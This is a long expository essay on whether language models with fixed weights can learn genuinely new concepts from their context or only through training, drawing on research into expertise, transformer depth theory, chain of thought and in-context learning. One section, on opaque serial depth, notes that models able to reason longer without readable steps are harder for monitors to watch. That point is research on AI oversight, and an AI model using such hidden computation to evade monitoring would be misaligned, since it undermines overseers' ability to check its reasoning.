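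In a survey, 320 people who had submitted solutions rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The effect was small, was based on only 39 winners, and was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded people who had worked in teams. The problems may also have favoured outsiders because insiders had already tried and failed to solve them.

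Still, outsiders clearly did no worse, though they were not beginners. About 65% of those surveyed had a PhD, and the winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others. Nearly three quarters of the winners built on earlier solutions, their own or someone else's. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem with ideas from electromagnetism. He lacked practice in chemical engineering but presumably had plenty in physics.

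### Intuition about something new

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, while Daniel Kahneman studied people whose intuition fails. When they set out to map their disagreements, they found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopts Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue from the situation brings back something the expert has stored. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust. It deserves trust only if the field has reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. A nurse's sense that a baby is ill can meet both conditions, while a trader's sense that a share will rise probably fails the first.

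No one can meet the second condition for a brand-new concept. The person who first thinks of it cannot have practised with it for ten years, so any fluency they start with must be in older concepts. A language model given a new textbook is in a similar position, since its weights already hold algebra, ordinary language and a lot of science. The premise could still hold in a weaker form. A discoverer works with the new concept for months and becomes fluent in it along the way. If later discoveries depend on this growing fluency, a model whose weights stay fixed may still fall behind the discoverer.

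### Rules and notation in place of intuition

A simple procedure can sometimes make a discovery without any intuition. Hayes describes BACON.1, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it considers their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it considers their product. It also looks for straight-line relations, and for anything that stays constant. Here is how these rules can lead to Kepler's third law, with D as a planet's distance from the Sun compared with the Earth's and P as the length of its year:

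| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON.1 also found Boyle's law and Ohm's law. But people had given it the right quantities to compare, and Hayes grants that a full account would have to explain why anyone examined those data.

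Notation can also reduce the amount of thinking a task requires. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them, and that good notation makes this possible. In calculus, for example, the chain rule is written dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx. The symbols look like fractions that cancel, so a student can write down the right answer with only a vague idea of why it is right. People still have to practise a notation before they can use it without thinking, but the notation itself is on the page, where a model can read it too.

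### What carries over to a model

People need chunks because their working memory is small, but a model's context can hold far more. A model can keep Faloon's 79 digits in its context without a retrieval structure, and a geometry postulate without compiling it into a rule. So the limits of human working memory are no reason to think that a model must learn a concept into its weights.

But practice also reduces the number of steps between seeing a problem and knowing what to do. The chess players had the board in front of them the whole time, so none of them had to remember the position. Once the familiar mate was blocked, the international masters who had missed the short one found it in 23 seconds on average, the masters in 44 and the candidate masters in 120. (They did have to keep the moves they imagined in mind, so memory still played some part.)

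A model has a comparable limit, because every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. This limits serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Suppose a textbook defines a glorn in terms of a frell, a frell in terms of a dask, and so on through six definitions. A reader who has only the book must look up all six in order, because each definition shows which term to look up next. Someone who has worked with glorns for years may need only one step. If a problem uses three such terms in sequence, the reader needs 18 steps, while the expert may need only three.

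A longer context window does not remove any of those steps, because all six definitions already fit. Training might, if it taught the model to go straight from the word to its meaning. The comparison with people therefore supports the claim that a model with a concept in its weights may do in one forward pass what would otherwise take several, but not the claim that context has no room for the concept. The extra steps are also less of a problem for a model, which can write each result down and read it back, than for a person, who may forget the first result while working on the fourth.

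### Which kinds of tacit knowledge text could carry

Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, and it took Western laboratories about 20 years to repeat the measurement. Collins (2001) used the case to distinguish five kinds of tacit knowledge, which differ in how well they can be written down:

- *Concealed knowledge* is what scientists keep to themselves or have no room to print. Text could carry all of it.
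- *Mismatched salience* means that two groups pay attention to different things, so one does not ask and the other does not mention it. More complete notes would help.
- *Ostensive knowledge* is easier to show than to describe.
- *Unrecognised knowledge* is something experimenters do without realising that it matters. A visitor may copy it by accident, but nobody can write it down until someone notices it.
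- *Uncognisable knowledge* includes the ability to form a natural sentence, which people have without knowing how they do it.

Models acquired this last ability in training, from example sentences rather than rules of grammar. This is some evidence that text can carry knowledge its writers could not have explained, though in this case the knowledge ended up in the weights.

Perceptual skill can be partly written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, but could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and drew up a list of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list became a course for new nurses. Nurses who read it still have to recognise each sign, but they know what to look for.

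Manual skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to convey in text. Written instructions can describe how to file an electrode, but a person still needs practice to do it well. This limitation matters for a model that directs laboratory work, but hardly at all for one that does mathematics.

Strategic skill, the sense of what to try next, matters most for discovery. A single strategic rule is often easy to state, like the geometry student's compiled rule to work on the angle once two pairs of sides are equal. Knowing which of many such rules applies is harder. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters could see that Bobby Fischer's or Garry Kasparov's idea was right when led through it, but could not have found it themselves.

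Even a large number of rules could fit in a model's context. If a chess master knows 50,000 patterns and each takes 20 tokens to write down, together they take a million tokens, about one full context window. The lower estimate of 10,000 patterns would take a fifth of that. But masters cannot simply list their patterns, and nobody has yet collected any for a new science, so a model would have to write its own from the problems it works through.

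## The argument that understanding must be in the weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the non-profit Astera who trained as a physicist, argued in a 2026 post that a language model with fixed weights cannot learn the way people do when they enter a new field. He doubts that notes would help a model much, even notes it wrote itself. In the comments he defended a stronger claim, that a model understands a concept only if the concept is in its weights. The commenters who disagreed mostly accepted his account of how a model works, but disputed how much a model can achieve by writing things down and rereading them.

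### Information and knowledge

Byrnes thinks longer contexts and better notes would leave most of the problem of getting models to keep learning after training unsolved. People who want models to do this often suggest these fixes because they worry that models lose track of information. But knowledge, in his sense, includes new ways of thinking about a subject, which later learning can build on. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself, gained such knowledge over a million games, and a person gains it over 20 years in a career. He says no set of notes could replace the 20 years a 15-year-old spends becoming a world expert.

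He accepts that future models might match what a group of brilliant people could do in one minute, because people learn very little in a minute. Over 100 years in a sealed building, the same people would found new sciences. He does not think models with fixed weights would do the same, however long their contexts.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with Grog, a caveman from 30,000 BC. Grog receives a database with the contents of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light. One entry gives the safe energy for a pulsed laser at a certain viewing distance. Grog does not know what a laser or a nanosecond is, and the entries that explain them are just as hard for him to understand. He would need years of study before he could use the database. Byrnes adds that someone from today would be equally helpless with the textbooks of 2100.

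One commenter objected that textbooks explain how facts fit together rather than just listing them. Another thought there was a big difference between owning 1,000 textbooks and reading them page by page. This commenter had noticed that Claude understood a book much better when it read the whole text in order than when it only had the text available. A model with a textbook in its context has processed every page, so Grog is a better analogy for a model that searches a database than for one that has read the book.

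### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, engineers train a model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers), and nothing that builds on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books do not answer, or take the subject further.

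Byrnes's reason is that the terms depend on one another. He cites a textbook sentence saying roughly that a row operation on a matrix M has the same effect as multiplying M by an elementary matrix E. This means nothing to a reader who has never heard of a matrix or a row operation, and the rest of the book is full of ranks, spans, bases and determinants. The model has one forward pass to understand enough of this to write a useful token. The next pass uses the same weights and looks at the context "with fresh eyes", so the book is as unintelligible as before, and so is whatever the model has just written.

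A student with the same books and a notepad would also be lost at first. After some weeks or months she would understand them, because her brain would have changed. Sending the notepad back to her earlier self would not help much, since she would still have to do the learning. For the same reason, Byrnes expects no benefit from giving the model the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped to invent the subject in the 19th century.

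Nobody had run this holdout experiment when he wrote, though a model whose training text ends in 1930 allows similar tests on later subjects. The results would also be hard to interpret. In another online discussion, a researcher proposed the same kind of test with angular momentum but later decided the proposal was too vague. People now define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors, but physicists had worked out a lot about it before the cross product existed, so it is unclear whether the training text should include the cross product.

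Linear algebra raises this problem on a larger scale. Quantum mechanics, modern statistics and most of machine learning depend on it, so they would have to be left out of the training data too. The resulting model would know much less science and might reason worse in general. If it failed to learn linear algebra from textbooks in its context, the cause could be its poor training rather than the limits of context. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a copy of the finished model on the same textbooks. If the copy succeeded where the original failed, the difference would probably be due to whether the concept was in the weights or in the context.

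### Signs from existing models

Instead of the experiment, Byrnes offers observations about existing models, such as that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Such spending is to be expected if models can use only the concepts they were trained on. But companies would also have reason to buy the data if learning in the weights were just cheaper or more reliable than learning in context.

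He also mentions that people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts. Mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new ways of framing a subject. Wu and Xiao found that falling back on a familiar meaning is a real weakness when the definition of a redefined word is left out, but GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the definition when it was present. The mathematicians were judging the models of the time, and later discoveries are a better test of their view.

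Finally, he says that models do best on common, self-contained tasks and are more likely to fail in a company's private codebase, with its many interlocking peculiarities. This example is closest to the linear algebra case, because the parts of a codebase also make sense only in terms of one another. But private codebases are often badly documented and too long for the context window, and either problem could cause the failures.

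### Why the number of layers matters

The technical core of the argument is serial depth. Information in a standard model moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so what layer 7 computes at the 12th token cannot reach layer 4 at the 72nd. Each layer can work on many parts of the text at once, but Byrnes argues that some ideas have to be worked out in order. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and he does not see how any layer could make progress on eigenvectors unless earlier layers had already made sense of matrix multiplication.

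Suppose a book has a chain of 40 definitions, each using the one before, and a model needs three layers to work out each. The first definition is ready at layer 3, the second at layer 6 and the 33rd at layer 99. The whole chain needs 120 layers, so a model with 100 layers cannot finish it in one pass. Reading the book in order does not help, because a later page can use an earlier definition only in the layers above the one where it became ready.

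Writing does help. Suppose the model works out ten definitions, which takes 30 layers, and writes down the result. The result enters the next pass at the bottom, so the 11th definition is ready at layer 3 instead of layer 33. Four passes cover all 40 definitions, as long as each result fits into one token. (Two would be enough if the model went as far as it could each time, since 33 definitions fit into one pass.)

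The example assumes the model must take the definitions one by one, which is not always true. If a glorn is a kind of frell, a frell a kind of dask and so on, the model can look up every term in the book at the same time. In the following rounds, it can skip ahead from each term by two places in the chain, then four, then eight. Six rounds cover 64 places, so at three layers a round, the chain of 40 takes 18 layers instead of 120.

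Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that shortcuts of this sort work for two important kinds of problem. One is deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The other is keeping track of a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads a sequence. For both, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length:

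| Layers | Largest network | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 points | 107 symbols |
| 80 | 2.1 billion points | 440,000 symbols |

These figures show what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find that setting. The shortcut also requires combining two links of the chain before knowing what comes earlier. That is possible with links like "a glorn is a kind of frell". But Byrnes's argument requires that each idea in linear algebra make sense only after the previous one. This is plausible for some of the subject, but nobody has measured the longest such chain.

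### What a model can compute with and without writing

Theorists describe the power of a single pass with a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The circuits can grow wider with the input, within limits, but not deeper. A model with a fixed number of layers stays inside this class if it has to answer at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what the model gains if it first writes some tokens of its own:

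| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably leaves out following some simple machines with a fixed number of states |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and probably not whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
| About n | The final state of any machine with a fixed number of states |
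| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n |

"Probably" marks results that depend on conjectures most theorists believe but nobody has proved, and the gains in the last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the intuition that the number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can take without writing, but writing T tokens lets it take about T steps.

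The last row shows that fixed weights do not make learning impossible in principle. A model that writes enough can carry out any reasonably fast algorithm, including one that trains another neural network. Byrnes accepts this, and his claim is about what models can do in practice. He says that a model could imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, without understanding what the machine was doing, and that no real model will learn linear algebra this way. A rough count supports him, since writing out new values for a billion weights just once, at one token each, would fill a million-token context window 1,000 times.

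He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much a model can do in one pass. Their main puzzle amounts to reading a list of rotations and naming the final orientation of an object that has 60 possible orientations. Small models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved every list, including the longest, which had 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

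They also trained models to answer without notes. A model with two layers could keep track of about eight rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. The number of rotations grew faster than the number of layers, as one would expect if the layers combined rotations in groups. But both shortcuts and notes can be hard to learn. An easier version of the puzzle has a shortcut for the whole answer, and the models did not learn it in training. Models that learned to write down only some of the orientations never did better than guessing, so writing a result after every ten definitions may be harder to train than expected from the arithmetic.

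The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* hold for every standard transformer, however it was trained. Fine-tuning a model on a textbook therefore gives it no extra depth, though it can replace a chain of definitions with a stored result. If a proof needs 1,000 steps in sequence, the model has to write some of them down whether it holds the concepts in its weights or in its context. The only disadvantage of context is that the model must rebuild a concept from its definitions. How much this matters depends on whether the model must do so in every pass or can do it once and write down a reusable result.

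### How deep current models are

The depth of a single pass also interests researchers who monitor models, because a model that can reason for longer without writing is harder to watch. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest computation a model can do without producing readable steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard model:

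depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the context in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. Each step is a very small operation on two numbers, so each layer contains dozens of steps. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and a context of 4,096 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 12 + 17) = 8,100 steps. Extending the context to a million tokens raises it only to 8,900. A longer context therefore gives the model far more text but hardly any more steps for processing it.

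Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, running some layers more than once before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, says this adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers would.

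Models have improved enormously since GPT-4 without becoming much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers have increased the total number of serial steps by having models write more. This shows that a roughly constant depth per token has left a lot of room for progress, but not that models can learn new concepts from context.

### Notes as a longer textbook

The first commenter to reply on this point said that a model does not have to do all its learning in one forward pass. It can leave itself notes, for example about where to look the next time it meets a certain kind of bug. Byrnes answered with the linear algebra experiment. The commenter agreed that current models would fail it, but described how a better one might succeed. A model computes each token from its weights and the KV cache, and useful information could come from either. A model that had worked out what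 a matrix is could write a clear explanation, and the cache entries for that explanation would then serve the same purpose as updated weights.

Byrnes objected that nothing in the cache can move down to a lower layer. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that written tokens can carry results back to the bottom layer. If the model writes that one can think of a matrix as a way of transforming vectors, its early layers can make sense of that sentence. The cache entry for the full stop could then hold a rich representation of a matrix, at a low enough layer for later layers to build on.

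Byrnes replied that the textbook probably contains that sentence already. He argued that a chain of thought only adds tokens, so the book and the notes together make a longer textbook, and the model still has one forward pass to read it and write something useful. He claimed that no text, however good, could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

The theorems do not prove this, because they limit the depth of a pass but do not show how much depth an explanation of eigenvectors needs. A model also does not need to grasp the whole concept to write one useful token. Suppose it has to check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the book explains how to multiply a matrix by a vector. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the second gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is three times (1, 1), so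 (1, 1) is an eigenvector. Each line of the model's notes takes only arithmetic and one instruction from the book. The notes also contain the results so far on this particular problem, which the book does not.

Byrnes could fairly reply that this is the Turing machine again, and that following a recipe is not understanding. If a problem about vibrating bridges never mentions eigenvectors, nothing in the recipe would lead anyone to think of them. A mathematician may think of them at once. A model with only the book would have to make the connection in one pass, or write down several ideas and test them. His argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a model can use such a concept unprompted than against the claim that it can apply one on request.

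The commenter later returned to the thread, a little less confident but still unconvinced, and suggested that a text that explains linear algebra well enough might exist for some near-future model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers, including analogies made for itself. The model could write several explanations for later passes to choose from, and learn to notice when it had not understood a passage and look for a better one. This might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra, which the commenter thinks consists mostly of a few important contributions.

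Theory cannot settle whether new concepts must be learned into the weights or can be held in context. It shows that one pass cannot follow a chain of steps of unlimited length, and that a long enough chain of thought can. Only experiments can show whether a short explanation makes a new concept usable in one pass, and whether training produces models that write such explanations.

### What fits through one token

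Another commenter worried about how little information a token carries. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The top-layer state that produces this choice may have 4,096 numbers, which take up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. To get anything else back to the early layers, the model has to write it into further tokens or compute it again.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the rest of the computation "depth-frozen". It remains in the cache, but only the layers above the one that produced it can read it, and the top layer's output does not enter the cache. Even a 500-token explanation carries at most about 8,300 bits, and usually much less, because many of the words are predictable. Still, a few words can have a large effect if they refer to something already in the weights. For example, telling a model that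 a certain matrix acts like a rotation takes only a few tokens, and the model has already learned a great deal about rotations.

A commenter who found Byrnes's argument fairly convincing asked what would happen if the first layer could use the last layer's output for the previous token. The full-bandwidth transformer does this by combining the whole top-layer state with the token the model has just written and feeding both into the next pass. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. Full-bandwidth models with a billion weights matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often reasoned in fewer words. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a variant in which each layer can read the previous token's results from the same layer and every layer above it.

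Wang and colleagues point out that their change does not make the number of serial steps grow any faster with the number of tokens. A model can already continue a computation from one pass to the next by writing tokens, and the new connection only lets more information through. Their results suggest that the one-token bottleneck hurts performance. But they measured this on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and language, so the results do not show how much the bottleneck matters for a concept missing from the weights.

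The commenter who suggested the change also saw a possible objection to it. The first layer's weights would still contain nothing about the new concept, however much information reached them. One answer is that the weights could hold a general method of learning, while the activations, the temporary numbers inside a running model, could hold what the model has learned.

### Whether a model can learn how to learn

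Byrnes argues against this idea in his original post. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds. A transformer trains on the record of the program's moves until it can predict them. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the program would, until it played better than anything in the record.

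He says it would not, because the frozen transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what the program achieved by changing its weights millions of times. He grants that attention can imitate a few such changes, but believes that the only practical way to get the result of millions is to make them. He adds that 10,000 forward passes with a chain of thought would not change this conclusion, which he extends to reinforcement learning.

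Some commenters pointed to researchers who claim to have trained models of this kind. Byrnes replied that the researchers had confused learning a task from a teacher with learning how to learn. If a friend spends an hour finding an enemy's weak point in a video game, someone watching can then beat the same enemy in five minutes, but has not become a better learner. He suggested ending the training record while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student goes on to find better strategies by itself. One commenter had thought a published graph showed such improvement, but agreed after a second look that it did not.

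Another commenter tried something similar on a small scale, with a recurrent network that learned to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. It had trained on games of 50 steps, and it kept learning successfully up to the 100th step. This shows that a network with fixed weights can keep learning longer than any example in its training. It is weak evidence about linear algebra, though, because the network was not a transformer and the problem involves no new concepts.

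Byrnes's test is also stricter than the textbook case requires. The transformer in his example has to match a particular learning algorithm over millions of steps, with no one to explain the game. A model with a textbook can learn in any way that works, and the book's authors have already done most of the discovery.

### How many new concepts research needs

Even if Byrnes is right, the limit may not matter much for a lot of research. The commenter who had defended written notes argued that this is true of AI research, because statistics, deep learning and theoretical computer science already have well-developed concepts, which models learn in training, and many possible improvements to AI need very little beyond them. In the discussion that included the angular momentum test, someone else argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so a model could achieve a lot by using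 existing ones skilfully.

Byrnes uses a similar point to argue that success at long programming tasks is not evidence that models can learn from context. People can easily picture an absurd scene they have never seen, such as a fluffy pink microphone dropping from the sky onto a pitch covered in rabbits, because all the parts are familiar. In the same way, he thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take other people eight hours. By this standard, a discovery by a model with fixed weights counts against him only if the model had to build on a new concept, rather than combine old ones in a way nobody had tried. He also doubts that models could train themselves on new concepts of their own.

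## What a model builds inside itself from its context

If a model with fixed weights learns a concept from its context, the change must happen in its activations, because nothing else changes while it reads. Researchers can record activations to see what the model has built from a text, and alter them to test whether the model uses it. Familiar words are a good place to start, because they show how a concept already learned into the weights appears in the activations.

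### How a familiar word becomes one unit

Models receive many words in pieces. "Unhappiness", for example, may arrive as "un", "h" and "appiness", which mean little separately. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that a model's early layers merge such pieces into a representation of the whole word, at the position of the last piece. They took the activations at that position in Llama 2, which has 32 layers, and inserted them into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time, although the prompt did not contain it.

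Llama 2 also represents real words differently from nonsense made of the same kinds of pieces. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy from the activations at the last piece, but only 61% from those at the piece before it. So most of the difference appears only once the word is complete.

Busigin and Pinter (2026, *Inside the LLM Word Factory*) worked out how a model joins the pieces of a word by splitting ordinary words and copying activations from one run of the model to another. Attention first carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. The feedforward part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then combines this signal with the last piece to form the word. All twelve models they tested used these two steps. Llama 2 had mostly finished by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six.

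The model seems to store the word in its feedforward weights. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked the model for their capitals. It answered 74% correctly when they deleted a few feedforward results at random, but only 41% when they deleted the same number of results that carried the country's name.

Models may store longer units too. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models built a single representation of the name "Beats Music". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) lists "hydroxyl", "reticulum" and "thank you for your understanding" among the sequences that models appear to treat as single items.

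These units are the nearest thing in a model to a chess master's chunks. Training puts them in the weights, and the model recognises them within a few layers. They can be as specific as the master's patterns. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued much as it would after the whole word, for example with "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model produced "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

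### What happens to an unfamiliar term

A model has no stored unit for an invented word like "glorn". Its early layers can combine the word's pieces, but its feedforward weights have no meaning to add, so the meaning must come from the definition, through attention. The same may be true of some real words. For 22.6% of the words that Llama 2 receives in pieces, Kaplan and colleagues could not recover the word from any layer. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that also exist as single tokens, and they leave open whether rare words and technical terms merge in the same way.

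Adding a new word to a language model's vocabulary takes very little training. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a method that freezes a model and trains only the list of numbers representing the new word. In one experiment, the training examples paired the word with very short answers, and the model learned to answer that way whenever a request included the word. When the researchers asked for synonyms, it produced "lack". This synonym also led to a short answer, though it had looked like a mistake. When they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied with little more than a list of ingredients.

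But the model could already write short answers, so the new word gave it a name for something its weights contained. A student of linear algebra has to learn more than new names for things they already know.

### Reading as a step of training

Some researchers think that a model reading examples does something close to training on them. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Gradient descent is training by small adjustments that reduce the error.

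Suppose the task is to predict y from x with the formula y = wx. The context gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, so the right value of w is 2. Training starts from w = 0, and one step of gradient descent changes w by

Δw = −η × average of (wx − y)x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If η is 0.2, the average is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5, so w becomes 1. For a new x of 3, the formula now predicts 3, which is halfway to the right answer of 6.

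A linear attention layer, which leaves out the exponential in ordinary attention, can get the same 3 without ever computing w. It uses the x of each example as the key, the y as the value and the new x as the query:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

Here 0.1 is η divided by the number of examples. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their answers, which leaves 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5, so the prediction rises to 4.5, and a third layer raises it to 5.25. Two and three steps of gradient descent give exactly these results by changing the weight and leaving the data as it is. The layers change the data instead, using the same weights throughout.

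Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems and found that the layers ended up with almost the same weights as the ones in the proof. Deeper models learned a method somewhat better than plain gradient descent. They expected these results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and later work supports this. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) compared a model trained on a copying task with one trained on regression. Only the model trained on copying developed induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This suggests that how a model learns from its context depends on what it was trained to do.

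The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can take in a forward pass. If each layer performs one step, a model with 100 layers can take at most 100, while the program in Byrnes's Breakout example changes its weights a million times.

### Reading as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that covers ordinary attention and any kind of text. When a layer processes a token that follows a context, it produces the same output as it would for the token alone if its weights were slightly different. The paper also gives a formula for the difference in weights.

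Let a be the output of attention for the token alone and a′ its output when the context is present. The feedforward part of the layer begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W. The smallest change of W that can replace the context is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. With this change, (W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and suppose the context moves the output of attention from a = (1, 1) to a′ = (3, 1). Then:

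- With the context, the layer computes Wa′ = (3 + 2, 1) = (5, 1).
- The difference a′ − a is (2, 0), and W turns it into (2, 0). Multiplying this by the row (1, 1) and dividing by 2 gives a ΔW with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).
- Without the context, the changed matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (0, 1), and it turns (1, 1) into (5, 1) as well.

ΔW has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of a single row and it can hold far less information than W. A fuller version of the theorem covers a stack of layers, and in a ten-layer model the two computations differed by about a millionth.

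Reading a context differs from fine-tuning because the change ΔW depends on the token the model is processing. Suppose attention outputs (1, −1) for another token without the context and (1, 0) with it. The ΔW from the example turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so it has no effect on this token, which needs a different change with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5). The model therefore has to use the context again for every new token.

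The model never actually makes the implied change to W, and once the text leaves the context, its effect is gone. The theorem also holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, which learns nothing useful from what it reads. So the equivalence can't show that reading a text has the same effect as training on it. Better evidence comes from a regression experiment in which Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same examples it had read, and its weights changed in much the same direction as the theorem implied.

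Researchers have looked for a single weight change that could replace the context for every token. In a one-layer model trained on regression, they fitted one to as many as 100 queries, and it also replaced the context fairly well for new queries. Such a change could last, but only if someone computes it and stores it in the weights.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

These theorems describe what a layer computes, but they don't show whether a model forms anything like a new concept. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this by placing 16 ordinary, unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 only the list of words along the way, not the grid.

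As the list grew longer, the model's representations of the words took on the shape of the grid. Park and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions and could see the grid's rows and columns. The total squared distance between the representations of neighbouring words reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

The old meanings remained, however. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest patterns in the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order.

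Park and colleagues concluded that models can reorganise their representations to fit a meaning that only the context provides. But *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* points out that a model can continue a random walk just by copying earlier pairs of words. If "bird" once followed "apple", the two are neighbours, so "bird" is a valid next word when "apple" appears again. Switching off the attention heads that do this copying made the model much worse at the task. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) argues that models probably combine copying with a representation of the hidden structure.

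### Having a map without using it

A good way to separate copying from understanding is to set a task that copying cannot solve. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models (three versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2). They used grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. When it was in the model's own unfinished reply, so that the next word came immediately, the models reliably continued with a valid neighbour. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Their representations reflected the grid at least as well in this second case, so a worse map was not the cause. Longer walks did not help. Copying would explain the result, because an induction head looks for earlier occurrences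 of the current token, and the current token was no longer the last word of the walk.

The second experiment tested whether the models could use the grid in a new way. After the walk, they saw several worked examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and then had to apply it to a new word. On the 16-word grid, they got about 40% right, both for this rule and for a rule of one step down, which is not much better than guessing. For one step down, picking any neighbour seen in the walk is right 33% of the time. For two steps down, the six examples and the question use up 13 of the 16 words, so picking one of the remaining three is also right a third of the time.

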